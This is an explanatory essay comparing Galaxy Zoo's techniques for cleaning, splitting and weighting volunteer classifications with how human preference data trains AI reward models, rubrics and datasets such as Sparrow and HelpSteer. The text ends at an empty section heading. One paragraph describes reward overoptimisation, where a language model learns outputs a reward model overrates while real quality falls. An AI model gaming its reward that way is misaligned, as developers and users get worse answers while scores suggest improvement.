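# Galaxy Zoo's methods for combining volunteer labels, and whether they carry over to human feedback for AI

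## What Galaxy Zoo does, and how human feedback trains AI systems

Galaxy Zoo is an online project in which members of the public look at pictures of galaxies and answer simple questions about their shapes. Astronomers combine the answers, about forty for each galaxy, into catalogues for research. They also train neural networks on the answers to classify the galaxies that volunteers don't have time for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI systems, begins in a similar way. People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

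Galaxy Zoo and human feedback for AI both start from large numbers of quick judgements by people who make mistakes and disagree. Since 2007, Galaxy Zoo's astronomers have worked on how to decide which judgements to throw out and whose to count for more, and how to correct mistakes that nearly everybody makes. AI developers could borrow these methods if judging a chatbot's answer is enough like judging a galaxy.

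### The origins of Galaxy Zoo

Astronomers sort galaxies by morphology, their visible shape. The two main classes are spirals, which are rotating discs with arms, and ellipticals, which are smooth and rounded. In 2007 astronomers generally thought that spirals were blue, a sign of youth, and ellipticals were red, a sign of age. Kevin Schawinski, then a graduate student at the University of Oxford, suspected that there were many exceptions and that studying them could show how galaxies form.

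Somebody had to look at the pictures to find the blue ellipticals Schawinski was after, because software was not yet good enough. The common shortcut of selecting ellipticals by their red colour would have excluded them. Figures in *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) suggest how much the selection method matters. Among ellipticals that Schawinski's group had picked by eye, 18% showed spectral signs of star formation, compared with 5% in an earlier sample that other astronomers had picked by other criteria.

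The sociologist Matthew Salganik describes that first effort in the *Galaxy Zoo* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research. Schawinski classified about 50,000 galaxies in seven 12-hour days, or roughly one every six seconds. That was about 5% of the galaxies in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which had photographed around a quarter of the sky. Having one person look once at each galaxy was slow, and it also gave no way to tell how often that person was wrong. Lintott and colleagues wanted many independent classifications of each galaxy partly to measure the error.

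Schawinski and a fellow astronomer, Chris Lintott, thought up the website in an Oxford pub. It opened on 11 July 2007, according to *Galaxy Zoo 1* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2010), the paper that released the full data. The collection held 893,212 objects.

A new visitor read a short tutorial and took a quiz on 15 galaxies that the team had already classified. Anyone who got more than 11 right could start. The site then showed a galaxy picked at random, with six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (such as one seen edge-on), merger, and "star or don't know". Clicking a button brought up the next galaxy. The team left out finer distinctions, such as whether a spiral had a bar across its centre, and kept the quiz easy so that as many people as possible would take part. Later editions replaced the six buttons with a branching series of questions.

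About 100,000 people gave more than 40 million classifications, a mean of 38 per galaxy. The most common total was around 30 per person, but a few people did more than 100,000 each. By Salganik's account, only about 80% of galaxies fit the pattern of blue spirals and red ellipticals, which confirmed Schawinski's suspicion.

### Split, apply, combine

Salganik says Galaxy Zoo followed a recipe common to most projects of this sort, which he calls "split, apply, combine". The team split the job of classifying a million galaxies into a million tasks, one for each galaxy. Volunteers, working independently, applied the same operation to each galaxy. The team then combined the results by cleaning, debiasing and weighting them.

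Cleaning means removing votes that are not real judgements. Lintott and colleagues looked for anyone who had classified two or more galaxies more than five times each. Galaxies were shown at random, so this hardly ever happens by chance. Even someone who classified 100,000 galaxies would have only about a 1 in 450 chance of seeing even one galaxy six times, let alone two. The team found 36 such users, fewer than 0.05% of participants, who may have been running an automated script or had a faulty browser, and discarded all their votes. When anyone else had classified a galaxy more than once, the team kept only the first vote, to remove accidental double clicks and stop people from swaying a galaxy's result by voting repeatedly. Together, the two steps removed about 4% of the data.

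AI developers could adopt rules like these with little change, because the rules require only a log of who voted on what, not the right answers. But they catch very little. A volunteer who voted "elliptical" once for every galaxy would have passed, as would a paid annotator (a person who judges the outputs of an AI system) who always picks the first answer or asks a chatbot to choose. Volunteers have less reason to do this because they aren't paid. In a survey by Zooniverse, the platform that now hosts Galaxy Zoo, very few users reported having used AI to complete tasks (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026, *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*). The people who responded were probably among the more conscientious users, but the difference in motive remains, so developers who pay annotators should expect to need stronger checks.

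Debiasing corrects errors that most of the crowd makes in the same direction. For example, volunteers tended to call distant spirals elliptical because the arms fade from view. The team adjusted the votes for the estimated size of that effect. Weighting gives more influence to volunteers who seem to classify well.

Galaxy Zoo produces a vote fraction for each answer, which is the share of people who chose it. At first the team mostly sorted galaxies by a threshold, putting a galaxy in the "clean" sample if 80% of the votes agreed. But in a study of merging galaxies, every galaxy with at least 40% of its votes for "merger" was in fact a merger, and an 80% threshold would have left many of them out. Lintott and colleagues therefore published the vote fractions for all the galaxies in 2010 and let other astronomers choose their own thresholds.

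### Galaxy Zoo in 2026

Galaxy Zoo's success led to Zooniverse, a general platform for similar projects, founded in 2009 (Zooniverse, 2026). The platform passed one billion classifications in June 2026. Zooniverse's *One BILLION Classifications!* (2026) reports more than 3 million volunteers and 550 projects since 2007, and estimates that the classifications took around 2,000 years of full-time work. The University of Minnesota (2026), which runs the platform with the Adler Planetarium in Chicago and the University of Oxford, says the volunteers have contributed to more than 600 peer-reviewed publications.

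Galaxy Zoo is still running, with images from newer telescopes. In May 2026 it put up 10,359 images from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, its first from that telescope (Galaxy Zoo, 2026). The *Galaxy Zoo* page on Zooniverse shows that an image still needs 40 classifications before the site retires it. Smaller projects use fewer. For a study of galaxy collisions, described in Galaxy Zoo's *Exciting Results from Cosmic Disco*, 20 volunteers saw each image, and the team combined their votes into a single score from 1 (just starting to merge) to 4 (fully merged).

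In a larger change, volunteers now share the work with models trained on earlier volunteers' labels. For images from the James Webb Space Telescope, Galaxy Zoo (2025) planned to have its own model, ZooBot, label the easier galaxies and leave those with uncertain predictions to people. In a 2026 project on star-forming clumps, Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to correct boxes drawn by a model, then retrains the model on the corrections. Burgess and Blickhan report that nearly a third of Zooniverse projects use machine learning, and that volunteers' main worry about it is its effect on data quality.

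### How human feedback trains an AI system

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model with only this training can write fluently but still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard remedy as a sequence of three steps.

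The developer begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate those answers. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct answer to imitate. Most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

In the next step, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, which is called a preference comparison. In an example from the survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives the response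 a score. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

In the final step, the developer uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people prefer, so too much of this training can teach the language model to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Scores then rise while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from how it behaved after fine-tuning.

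The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should prefer A. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 points it is about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. A score therefore means nothing by itself, unlike a vote fraction, which can be interpreted for a single galaxy. Training starts from the annotators' actual choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

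A vote fraction can be turned into a score gap. If 40 annotators compared A with B and 29 chose A, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm of 29/11, about 0.97. But the usual training set, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is a list of pairs with one winner and one loser each, and the method doesn't require more than one person to judge each pair. Galaxy Zoo combines people's votes on each galaxy before training a model, whereas standard RLHF combines choices from different people on different prompts while training the reward model. The basic formula doesn't include who made each choice, so if two annotators want different things, their disagreement counts as random noise around one shared score.

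Some developers train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Human comparisons were also no longer the only source of feedback in 2025 and 2026. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI model makes the judgements, which is far cheaper but passes on that model's mistakes. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by running tests on code or comparing the answer to a mathematical problem with the known one. Human judgements matter most for what such a program cannot check, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is tactful, and for testing whether an AI judge agrees with the people it stands in for. People also help evaluate models by comparing answers from rival models, and their votes produce a ranking. Any gain from Galaxy Zoo's methods would therefore be limited to one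 part of AI training, but mistakes in that part are hard to notice.

### The argument for carrying the methods over

*Playing the Data*, a 2025 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, comes close to connecting citizen science with human feedback for AI. It draws on Borderlands Science and Project Discovery, two citizen-science projects that reached millions of people through video games. In Borderlands Science, players slide coloured tiles around a grid, and each tile stands for a piece of genetic data, as Delve's *When gamers become part of the AI supply chain* explains. *Playing the Data* proposes a framework for combining the players' noisy strategies and suggests implications for preference aggregation, the merging of many people's preferences into one. Because its tasks are lining up genetic sequences and sorting biological data into clusters, it is more a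 precedent for using crowds to train models than for having them judge what a chatbot writes.

The general case for transfer needs four premises:

1. Many people can judge each item cheaply, and a single judgement, though noisy, is right more often than chance.
2. People's errors are independent, so they tend to cancel when the votes are added up.
3. Everybody is judging the same thing, so the combined vote has a common target to approach.
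4. A model can learn the combined label from examples and apply it to items that nobody has judged.

If all four hold for preference comparisons as they do for galaxies, then Galaxy Zoo's ways of combining votes should give better reward models. The last is the least controversial, since both fields already train models on human judgements. In practice, paying forty annotators to judge each comparison would cost a developer a great deal, whereas Galaxy Zoo's forty volunteers cost it little.

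People who answer separately can still make the same mistake if an item is misleading, so their errors are not fully independent. Suppose 39 people each choose between two answers, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the rest. The majority will be right more than 99% of the time. On a misleading item, where each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about one time in ten, and adding more people makes it worse. Galaxy Zoo had this problem with distant spirals, so the assumption of independence does not hold fully even for galaxies.

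Most doubts about the comparison, however, concern expertise and ground truth. People often describe Galaxy Zoo as volunteers doing expert work without expert training. A sceptic can reply that a few minutes of teaching can prepare people to tell a spiral galaxy from an elliptical one, but not to tell sound medical advice from advice that merely reads well. If annotators cannot see the difference, their judgements may be no better than chance, in which case the argument's first premise is false.

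Ground truth is a correct answer that exists independently of the votes. A galaxy either has spiral arms or does not. But two annotators who prefer different answers may both be reporting their preferences accurately, so there may be no single correct answer. Even so, Galaxy Zoo's volunteers also had no verified answers to check their classifications against. The "correct" answers in the entrance quiz were classifications by team members, who had looked at the same kind of picture and dropped the galaxies they could not agree on.

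## Splitting one judgement into simple questions

The first Galaxy Zoo kept its task easy by leaving out the finer details of a galaxy's shape. Astronomers wanted those details because they hold clues to a galaxy's history. A bar of stars across the centre drives gas inwards, for example, and a central bulge suggests past mergers. Experts had recorded such features by eye, but their largest catalogue covered only 14,034 galaxies. Galaxy Zoo 2, which ran for just over 14 months from February 2009, covered 304,122. Its volunteers answered a series of short questions instead of having to learn an expert's classification scheme, and the astronomers built the detailed description from their answers.

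An annotator who picks the better of two chatbot replies is also making several judgements at once, about accuracy, clarity, tone and safety. The final choice doesn't show which of these decided it. A developer could instead ask about each one separately.

### The Galaxy Zoo 2 decision tree

The questions form a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) lists 11 questions with 37 possible answers. The table gives them in shortened form, with the number of the next question after each arrow.

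| No. | Question | Answers and next question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth and rounded, or not? | Smooth → 7; features or disk → 2; star or artifact → end |
| 2 | A disc seen edge-on? | Yes → 9; no → 3 |
| 3 | A bar through the centre? | Yes or no → 4 |
| 4 | A spiral arm pattern? | Yes → 10; no → 5 |
| 5 | How prominent is the bulge? | None, just noticeable, obvious or dominant → 6 |
| 6 | Anything odd? | Yes → 8; no → end |
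| 7 | How rounded? | Completely, in between or cigar-shaped → 6 |
| 8 | What is the odd feature? | Ring, lens or arc, disturbed, irregular, merger, dust lane or other → end |
| 9 | What shape is the edge-on bulge? | Rounded, boxy or none → 6 |
| 10 | How tightly wound are the arms? | Tight, medium or loose → 11 |
| 11 | How many arms? | 1, 2, 3, 4, more than 4 or can't tell → 5 |

Suppose a volunteer sees a barred spiral galaxy face-on, with two loose arms. The volunteer clicks "features or disk", then "no" to the edge-on question, "yes" to the bar and "yes" to the spiral arms. The volunteer then chooses "loose" and "2" for the arms and "just noticeable" for the bulge, and says that nothing is odd. That makes eight clicks. Someone who thought the same galaxy was smooth would make only three, because after that first answer the site would ask only how rounded it was and whether anything was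 odd.

Volunteers usually took one of the short routes. The 83,943 volunteers gave about 58.7 million answers in 16.3 million classifications, an average of 3.6 answers per classification. Branching saved them effort and kept them from being asked questions that make no sense, such as how many arms a galaxy has when it has none.

The wording of the questions matters as much as the branching. Volunteers choose between "smooth" and "features or disk", which describe what they can see. The astronomers' terms, "elliptical" and "spiral", depend on ideas about what kind of object a galaxy is. People who know no astronomy can answer a question about appearance, and astronomers can interpret the answers later.

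### Vote fractions deep in the tree

Half the galaxies in the main sample received 44 or more classifications, but far fewer people may reach a question deep in the tree. Here is an invented galaxy with 44 first votes:

| Question | People who answered | Answer of interest | Vote fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth or not? | 44 | 20 "features or disk" | 0.45 |
| Edge-on? | 20 | 17 "no" | 0.85 |
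| Bar? | 17 | 9 "yes" | 0.53 |
| Spiral arms? | 17 | 10 "yes" | 0.59 |
| Number of arms? | 10 | 6 "two" | 0.60 |

The bar fraction of 0.53 covers only the 17 volunteers who had already said "features or disk" and "not edge-on". Nine of them saw a bar, which is 20% of all 44 volunteers. The other 27 were never asked about a bar because they had already called the galaxy smooth, an artifact or an edge-on disc.

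Astronomers usually want the conditional fraction, because a person who sees no disc has no opinion about a bar in it. But the 17 people who reached the bar question are not a random sample of the 44. They could make out a faint disc, so they are probably more likely than the others to make out a faint bar, or to imagine one.

The fractions also vary more by chance when fewer people answer. If 17 people answer and the fraction is 0.53, its standard error (how far chance alone typically moves it) is about 0.12. With 44 people it would be about 0.075, and for the ten who counted the arms it is about 0.15.

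Willett and colleagues therefore set minimum requirements for a usable answer. To study bars, they advise using only galaxies with a fraction above 0.430 for "features or disk", a fraction above 0.715 for "not edge-on", and at least 20 answers to the bar question. They chose each cut-off so that more than 99% of the galaxies with 20 answers would pass it. The invented galaxy passes the first two tests but fails the last, with 17 answers. If the minimum were 10 answers, the cut-offs would drop to 0.227 and 0.519, and the galaxy would qualify. Their ready-made "clean" samples count a galaxy as barred only if its corrected bar fraction also reaches 0.8.

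AI developers would run out of answers much sooner, because they typically pay only a few people to judge each reply. If three annotators started this tree and dropped out at the same rate, on average about one would reach the bar question. A developer with so few annotators per reply would do better to ask all of them every question, or to ask each annotator a single question.

### Redrawing the tree

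A decision tree can record only what its answers allow. In Galaxy Zoo 2, a volunteer could report a merger only by first saying that something was odd and then choosing "merger" from a list of seven features. The site accepted one answer per question, so a volunteer who saw both a ring and a merging companion could report only one of them.

*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project changed its tree of questions for the sharper, deeper images from the Dark Energy Camera Legacy Survey. The team gave mergers their own question, at first with the answers "merging", "tidal" (for debris pulled out by gravity), "both" and "none". Two months into the last of three rounds of classification, they changed the answers to "merging", "major disturbance", "minor disturbance" and "none". The new answers describe more directly what a volunteer sees, and help separate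 large mergers from small ones. Volunteers had already finished 6,722 galaxies in that round before the change, so those galaxies have no answers to the revised question.

When astronomers compared the old votes with expert catalogues, they found that galaxies often had weak bars if the fraction of votes for a bar was between 0.2 and 0.5. Volunteers could only answer "yes" or "no", and they had split over small, faint bars. Galaxy Zoo therefore changed the answers to "strong", "weak" and "no".

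To measure the effect, Walmsley and colleagues had volunteers reclassify galaxies that experts had already examined. Of 220 galaxies in which the experts had found a bar, a majority of volunteers had voted for a bar in 120 (55%) under the old answers. Under the new answers, a majority did so in 184 (84%), counting "strong" and "weak" together. The new votes also separated barred from unbarred galaxies better than the old ones. Some of the rise might have come from a lower standard for bars, since two ways of saying yes would be expected to attract more votes than one, but a lower standard alone would not explain the better separation. New icons and examples probably helped too.

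When annotators disagree in AI feedback, the question itself may be at fault. If they split on whether a reply is "safe", a developer might do better by offering a middle answer than by hiring more people. However, changing the decision tree makes new results hard to compare with old ones. Galaxy Zoo now reduces this problem with neural networks that predict how volunteers would have answered the new questions about galaxies labelled earlier.

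### Separate rules and ratings for AI replies

DeepMind divided good behaviour for its chatbot Sparrow into 23 short rules, such as not making threats, not claiming to have feelings and not offering financial advice (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). An annotator received one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, then judged whether it had broken the rule. In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several replies overall.

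Glaese and colleagues compared their fine-grained rules with a single general rule not to say anything harmful. They collected 1,078 conversations, about half aimed at specific rules and half at the general one, and had other annotators rejudge them all. Agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Splitting the question improved agreement, though 0.53 is still modest.

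The separate answers also made better training data. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a reward model trained rule by rule correctly identified the one that broke the rule 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on one safe-or-unsafe label per conversation. When the researchers halved the training data, the figures fell to 81% and 69%. The two models also differed in design, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

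NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets split feedback by general qualities instead of rules. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators rated 37,120 samples. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three per reply. Annotators for both datasets rated five attributes from 0 to 4. The table shows how well they agreed. The scale again runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), and it penalises large differences more than small ones.

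| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Annotators agreed more on helpfulness, the broadest of the five attributes, than on coherence, complexity or verbosity, so a narrower question does not always produce more agreement. The figure for coherence may understate agreement, because nearly all the replies were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, which left few differences for annotators to agree on. The final figures also overstate agreement on helpfulness, because Wang and colleagues removed replies whose helpfulness ratings were far apart. But agreement on helpfulness was already well above agreement on those three attributes in the first ratings.

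A fair test of splitting needs both kinds of judgement about the same replies. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released preference comparisons for the HelpSteer2 replies. They trained several reward models and used the RewardBench benchmark to measure how often each model gave the better of two replies a higher score. A model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4%, one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%, and the best one trained from scratch on preference comparisons scored 92.7%. Asking about five qualities therefore gave no improvement over asking about one on this test. Combining the helpfulness ratings with the comparisons raised the score to 93.7%, or 94.1% after a further adjustment.

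The next dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), moved back towards an overall judgement. Its released label was a single preference on a six-step scale, with a sentence or two of justification. Agreement was 0.890, but only after the team had dropped outlying votes and samples with large disagreements. In the 2024 comparisons, similar filtering had raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. These high figures cover only the judgements left after filtering, so they don't show that an overall preference is easier to agree on than Sparrow's rules.

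Annotators had also written longer comments on the same replies, which *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turned into yes-or-no questions. A language model read each comment and extracted the principles behind it, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The researchers then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply satisfied a given principle. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, this model scored 83.6%, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on overall preferences between the same replies scored 78.5%. The gain was largest on the hard questions (80.5% against 64.2%), but the Bradley–Terry model did better on the easy ones.

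This is the best evidence here that splitting a judgement can beat a single overall preference, but the researchers chose which principle the new model applied to each category of test question. When it judged everything by accuracy of information, its score fell to 81.9%. On a second benchmark, JudgeBench, its lead over the Bradley–Terry model shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. Much of the benefit therefore depends on knowing which question matters for which reply.

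### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. HealthBench, a test of how well AI systems handle conversations about health, uses rubrics on a large scale. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes its 5,000 conversations and the rubrics written for them by 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, and an AI model checks replies against them.

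*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a model as well as test one. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually working from a reference answer. During training, an AI judge marked each new reply against the criteria. No annotator compared the replies, so human expertise came mainly through the reference answers.

On HealthBench, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on an AI judge's single mark out of 10. That comparison favours rubrics, because the judge was not given a reference answer. In a smaller test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a model trained with a judge that saw only the prompt and reply scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using rubrics written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, so the reference answers accounted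 for more of the improvement than splitting the judgement did. HealthBench itself marks by rubric, which may favour a model trained that way, although rubric training also brought a gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare rubrics with a reward model trained on human preferences.

They also tried using one fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, for every prompt. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what a particular question needed. Galaxy Zoo can use one tree of 11 questions for hundreds of thousands of galaxies because galaxies vary in a limited number of ways. Prompts for an AI vary more, and few useful criteria apply to both a request for a poem and a request for a drug dose.

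Developers have since used rubrics more widely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, covers their use both for tasks with no checkable answer and alongside automatic checks. In mathematics, for instance, a program can confirm the final answer while a rubric penalises faulty reasoning that happened to reach it.

### Turning the answers back into one score

Galaxy Zoo publishes a vote fraction for every answer, so it never has to decide whether a bar matters more than a spiral arm. An astronomer who studies bars can ignore the other fractions. When Walmsley and colleagues wanted a single number for bar strength, they added the fraction for "strong" to half the fraction for "weak". Anyone who prefers a different weight can recalculate from the published fractions.

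Reinforcement learning needs one score for each reply, so somebody must choose how to combine the answers before training begins. Changing the weights afterwards means training the model again. Gunjal and colleagues' most explicit method is a weighted average:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria that the reply meets) / (sum of all the weights)

They set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall.

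One of their medical prompts shows how much these numbers can matter. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, the right formula and the right dose. Three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall together reward explanation, use of the patient's data and a warning about overcorrection.

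The table shows the scores of two hypothetical replies under the original weights, and again with the weight of each essential criterion raised from 1 to 4. The long reply explains everything well but recommends the wrong dose, so it misses one essential criterion and meets the other six. The short reply gives only the right formula and dose.

| Reply | Essential criteria count 1.0 each | Essential criteria count 4.0 each |
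|---|---|---|
| Long, wrong dose | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 | 7.3 / 11.3 = 0.65 |
| Short, right dose | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 8.0 / 11.3 = 0.71 |

Under the original weights, training would push the model towards the long reply with the wrong dose. The higher weight reverses the ranking, as would any weight above 3.3. This can happen even when annotators agree on every criterion. More annotators would make the yes-or-no answers more certain but would not show which weights to use.

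Defenders of splitting can reply that an overall preference involves weights too. Each annotator applies their own without stating them, whereas others can inspect and criticise written weights. That is an advantage, but the developer still has to justify the weights. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, because these best separated the preferred replies from the rejected ones on RewardBench. In effect, they used overall judgements to set the weights for the separate ones.

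A developer can also change the formula. Sparrow's training used the plain average of its rule scores, each of which is the estimated probability that the chatbot kept that rule. If a reply scores 0.01 on one of 23 rules and 1 on the others, the average is still 0.96. When choosing between finished replies, Glaese and colleagues instead multiplied the rule scores together and took the 23rd root, which gives 0.82 here. Multiplying makes it harder for high scores on the other rules to offset one serious failure.

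The choice of weights often makes little difference. If one reply is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on one, it wins under any positive weights. Good qualities also tend to go together. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. Gunjal and colleagues found that the trained model did no worse when they removed the labels marking some criteria as more important (38.8% without the labels, 37.2% with them). They got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose a mark, although we then can't see how it weighs the criteria.

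But an average over many prompts can hide the cases where qualities conflict, which may be the most important ones. In Sparrow's training, rewarding overall preference alone made the replies more popular but also made the chatbot break its rules more often. A chatbot that refused every request would never break the rules, but it would be useless. Any single score for a whole reply therefore involves a trade-off between following the rules and being useful.

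### Qualities missing from the list

Some qualities belong to a reply as a whole. A letter of condolence can mention the person who died, offer help and stay polite, and still read as cold. The developer could add a question about warmth, but only after somebody noticed that the list lacked one. Qualities of writing also depend on each other and on the reader, while features of galaxies mostly do not. Whether a galaxy has a bar doesn't depend on how tightly its arms are wound, but extra detail in a reply may help a specialist and annoy someone in a hurry.

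The HelpSteer2 comparisons suggest that overall judgements capture some of what ratings miss. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, perhaps partly because a five-point scale is too coarse to show small differences.

Taking the questions from annotators' own comments, as RLBFF does, produces a longer list than a developer would probably write. The researchers ended up with 1,414 different principles. They kept a principle only if every annotator of that reply had mentioned something similar, which cut about 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. The filter removed mistakes and personal quirks, but probably also some real faults that only one person had noticed.

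Galaxy Zoo handles the same problem by asking "Is there anything odd?" about everything that a volunteer hasn't dismissed as a star or an artifact. Sparrow's general harm rule served a similar purpose. Annotators tried to make the chatbot break this rule in 566 conversations, and at least 19 of them revealed a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered. Although these were only about 3% of the total, each one showed the developers where a new rule might be needed.

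Catch-all questions are better for finding gaps than for calculating rewards. An astronomer who learns that a galaxy is odd can look at it, but a reward has to go up or down, and oddness might improve a joke and ruin a legal summary. An overall preference at least shows which way the score should move. Sparrow's developers used one alongside their rules to measure helpfulness, but had to decide how much it should count. They put the preference score and the average rule score on the same scale and added them, so the preference counted for as much as all the rules together.

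## Weighting volunteers by their reliability

A plain vote fraction counts careful and careless volunteers equally. Galaxy Zoo's astronomers tried to improve on this by giving each volunteer a reliability weight, which sets how much their votes count. A vote from a volunteer with a weight of 0.5 counts as half a vote.

Finding out which volunteers are reliable is the hard part. The astronomers had no answer key for a million galaxies, so at first they compared each volunteer's answers with those of the other volunteers. Later projects also tested volunteers on gold-standard items, whose accepted answers the researchers already knew.

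### Agreement with the crowd

For the 2008 catalogue, Lintott and colleagues assumed that people who usually agree with the majority are probably good classifiers. Everyone started with a weight of 1. The astronomers then alternated between two calculations:

*h*(*i*, *j*) = *A* × (sum of the weights of all volunteers who chose answer *j* for galaxy *i*)

*w*(*k*) = (sum of *h* for the answers that volunteer *k* gave) / (number of galaxies that *k* classified)

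The first formula measures the weighted support for each answer, with *A* as a scaling factor that keeps the average weight at 1. The second sets a volunteer's new weight to the average support for the answers they gave. New weights change the support, which changes the weights again, so the astronomers repeated both steps until the values converged.

Suppose that, on average, 80% of voters agree with one volunteer's answers and 40% agree with another's, while the average for all volunteers is 70%. If every galaxy has the same number of votes, the first round gives these two people weights of about 1.14 and 0.57. If five people like the first volunteer call a galaxy a spiral and five like the second call it elliptical, weighting raises the vote for "spiral" from 50% to 67%. In the next round, the five who said "spiral" get more credit for this galaxy than the other five.

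Faint galaxies could have distorted the weights, because even good classifiers disagree about them. Lintott and colleagues therefore calculated the weights from 257,000 of the larger, brighter galaxies and applied them to every vote.

The table shows how weighting changed the "clean" sample, which uses an 80% threshold. The last column gives the share of galaxies in the unweighted sample that kept the same classification in the weighted one.

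| Answer | Galaxies, equal votes | Galaxies, weighted votes | Increase | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical | 184,743 | 219,326 | 18.7% | 99.98% |
| Clockwise spiral | 17,100 | 17,571 | 2.8% | 99.70% |
| Anticlockwise spiral | 18,471 | 18,946 | 2.6% | 99.72% |
| Other spiral | 26,037 | 27,310 | 4.9% | 99.46% |
| Star or don't know | 8,074 | 8,134 | 0.7% | 99.75% |
| Merger | 961 | 1,062 | 10.5% | 99.48% |

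Weighting hardly ever removed a galaxy from its class. Even with a stricter 95% threshold, more than 99% of galaxies stayed in their class, except for mergers, where 60 out of 62 did. Weighting mainly moved borderline galaxies, especially ellipticals, over the threshold.

Part of that rise came from the buttons. Spirals had three and ellipticals had one, so two people who both recognised a spiral could still disagree about which way it turned. When Lintott and colleagues merged the three spiral answers and recalculated the weights from the same clicks, the weighted count of ellipticals dropped to 208,437, while the unweighted count stayed the same. A measure of reliability based on agreement therefore depends partly on which answers the site offers.

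The counts can't show whether the extra ellipticals were really elliptical. Lintott and colleagues warned that their scheme favours the majority, and that people can agree on a wrong classification. If a spiral's arms are so faint that only a quarter of volunteers notice them, the formula lowers the weights of the people who were right. Weighting can't fix errors that nearly everyone makes, and it may make them worse.

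Land, Lintott and colleagues (2008) also worried that weighting might penalise people who were more careful than average, in a companion study of whether spiral galaxies tend to rotate in one direction. Weighting did not significantly change their results, so they used the unweighted votes. Unweighted votes also made it easier to study parts of the data separately, because a weight links a person's vote on one galaxy to their votes on all the others.

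Astronomers still use this approach. *Cosmic Collisions I* (2026), a study of more than 14,000 galaxies seen by the James Webb Space Telescope, gives each volunteer a separate weight for each type of question, since someone may be good at spotting mergers but poor at spotting bars. The weight is the volunteer's rate of agreement with the majority multiplied by an experience factor. This factor is 0.5 for someone with one classification, 1 for someone with the average number (about 60) and 1.5 for the most active volunteer, who made 10,230 classifications. A newcomer whose only vote matched the majority would get a weight of 0.5, while the most active volunteer would get 0.9 for agreeing 60% of the time.

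The experience factor is based on the assumption that people improve with practice, which is plausible but not tested in the study. It also gives more influence to people who already have a lot. 44 volunteers supplied 37.6% of the classifications, so any habits they share have a large effect on the catalogue.

### The consistency score in Galaxy Zoo 2

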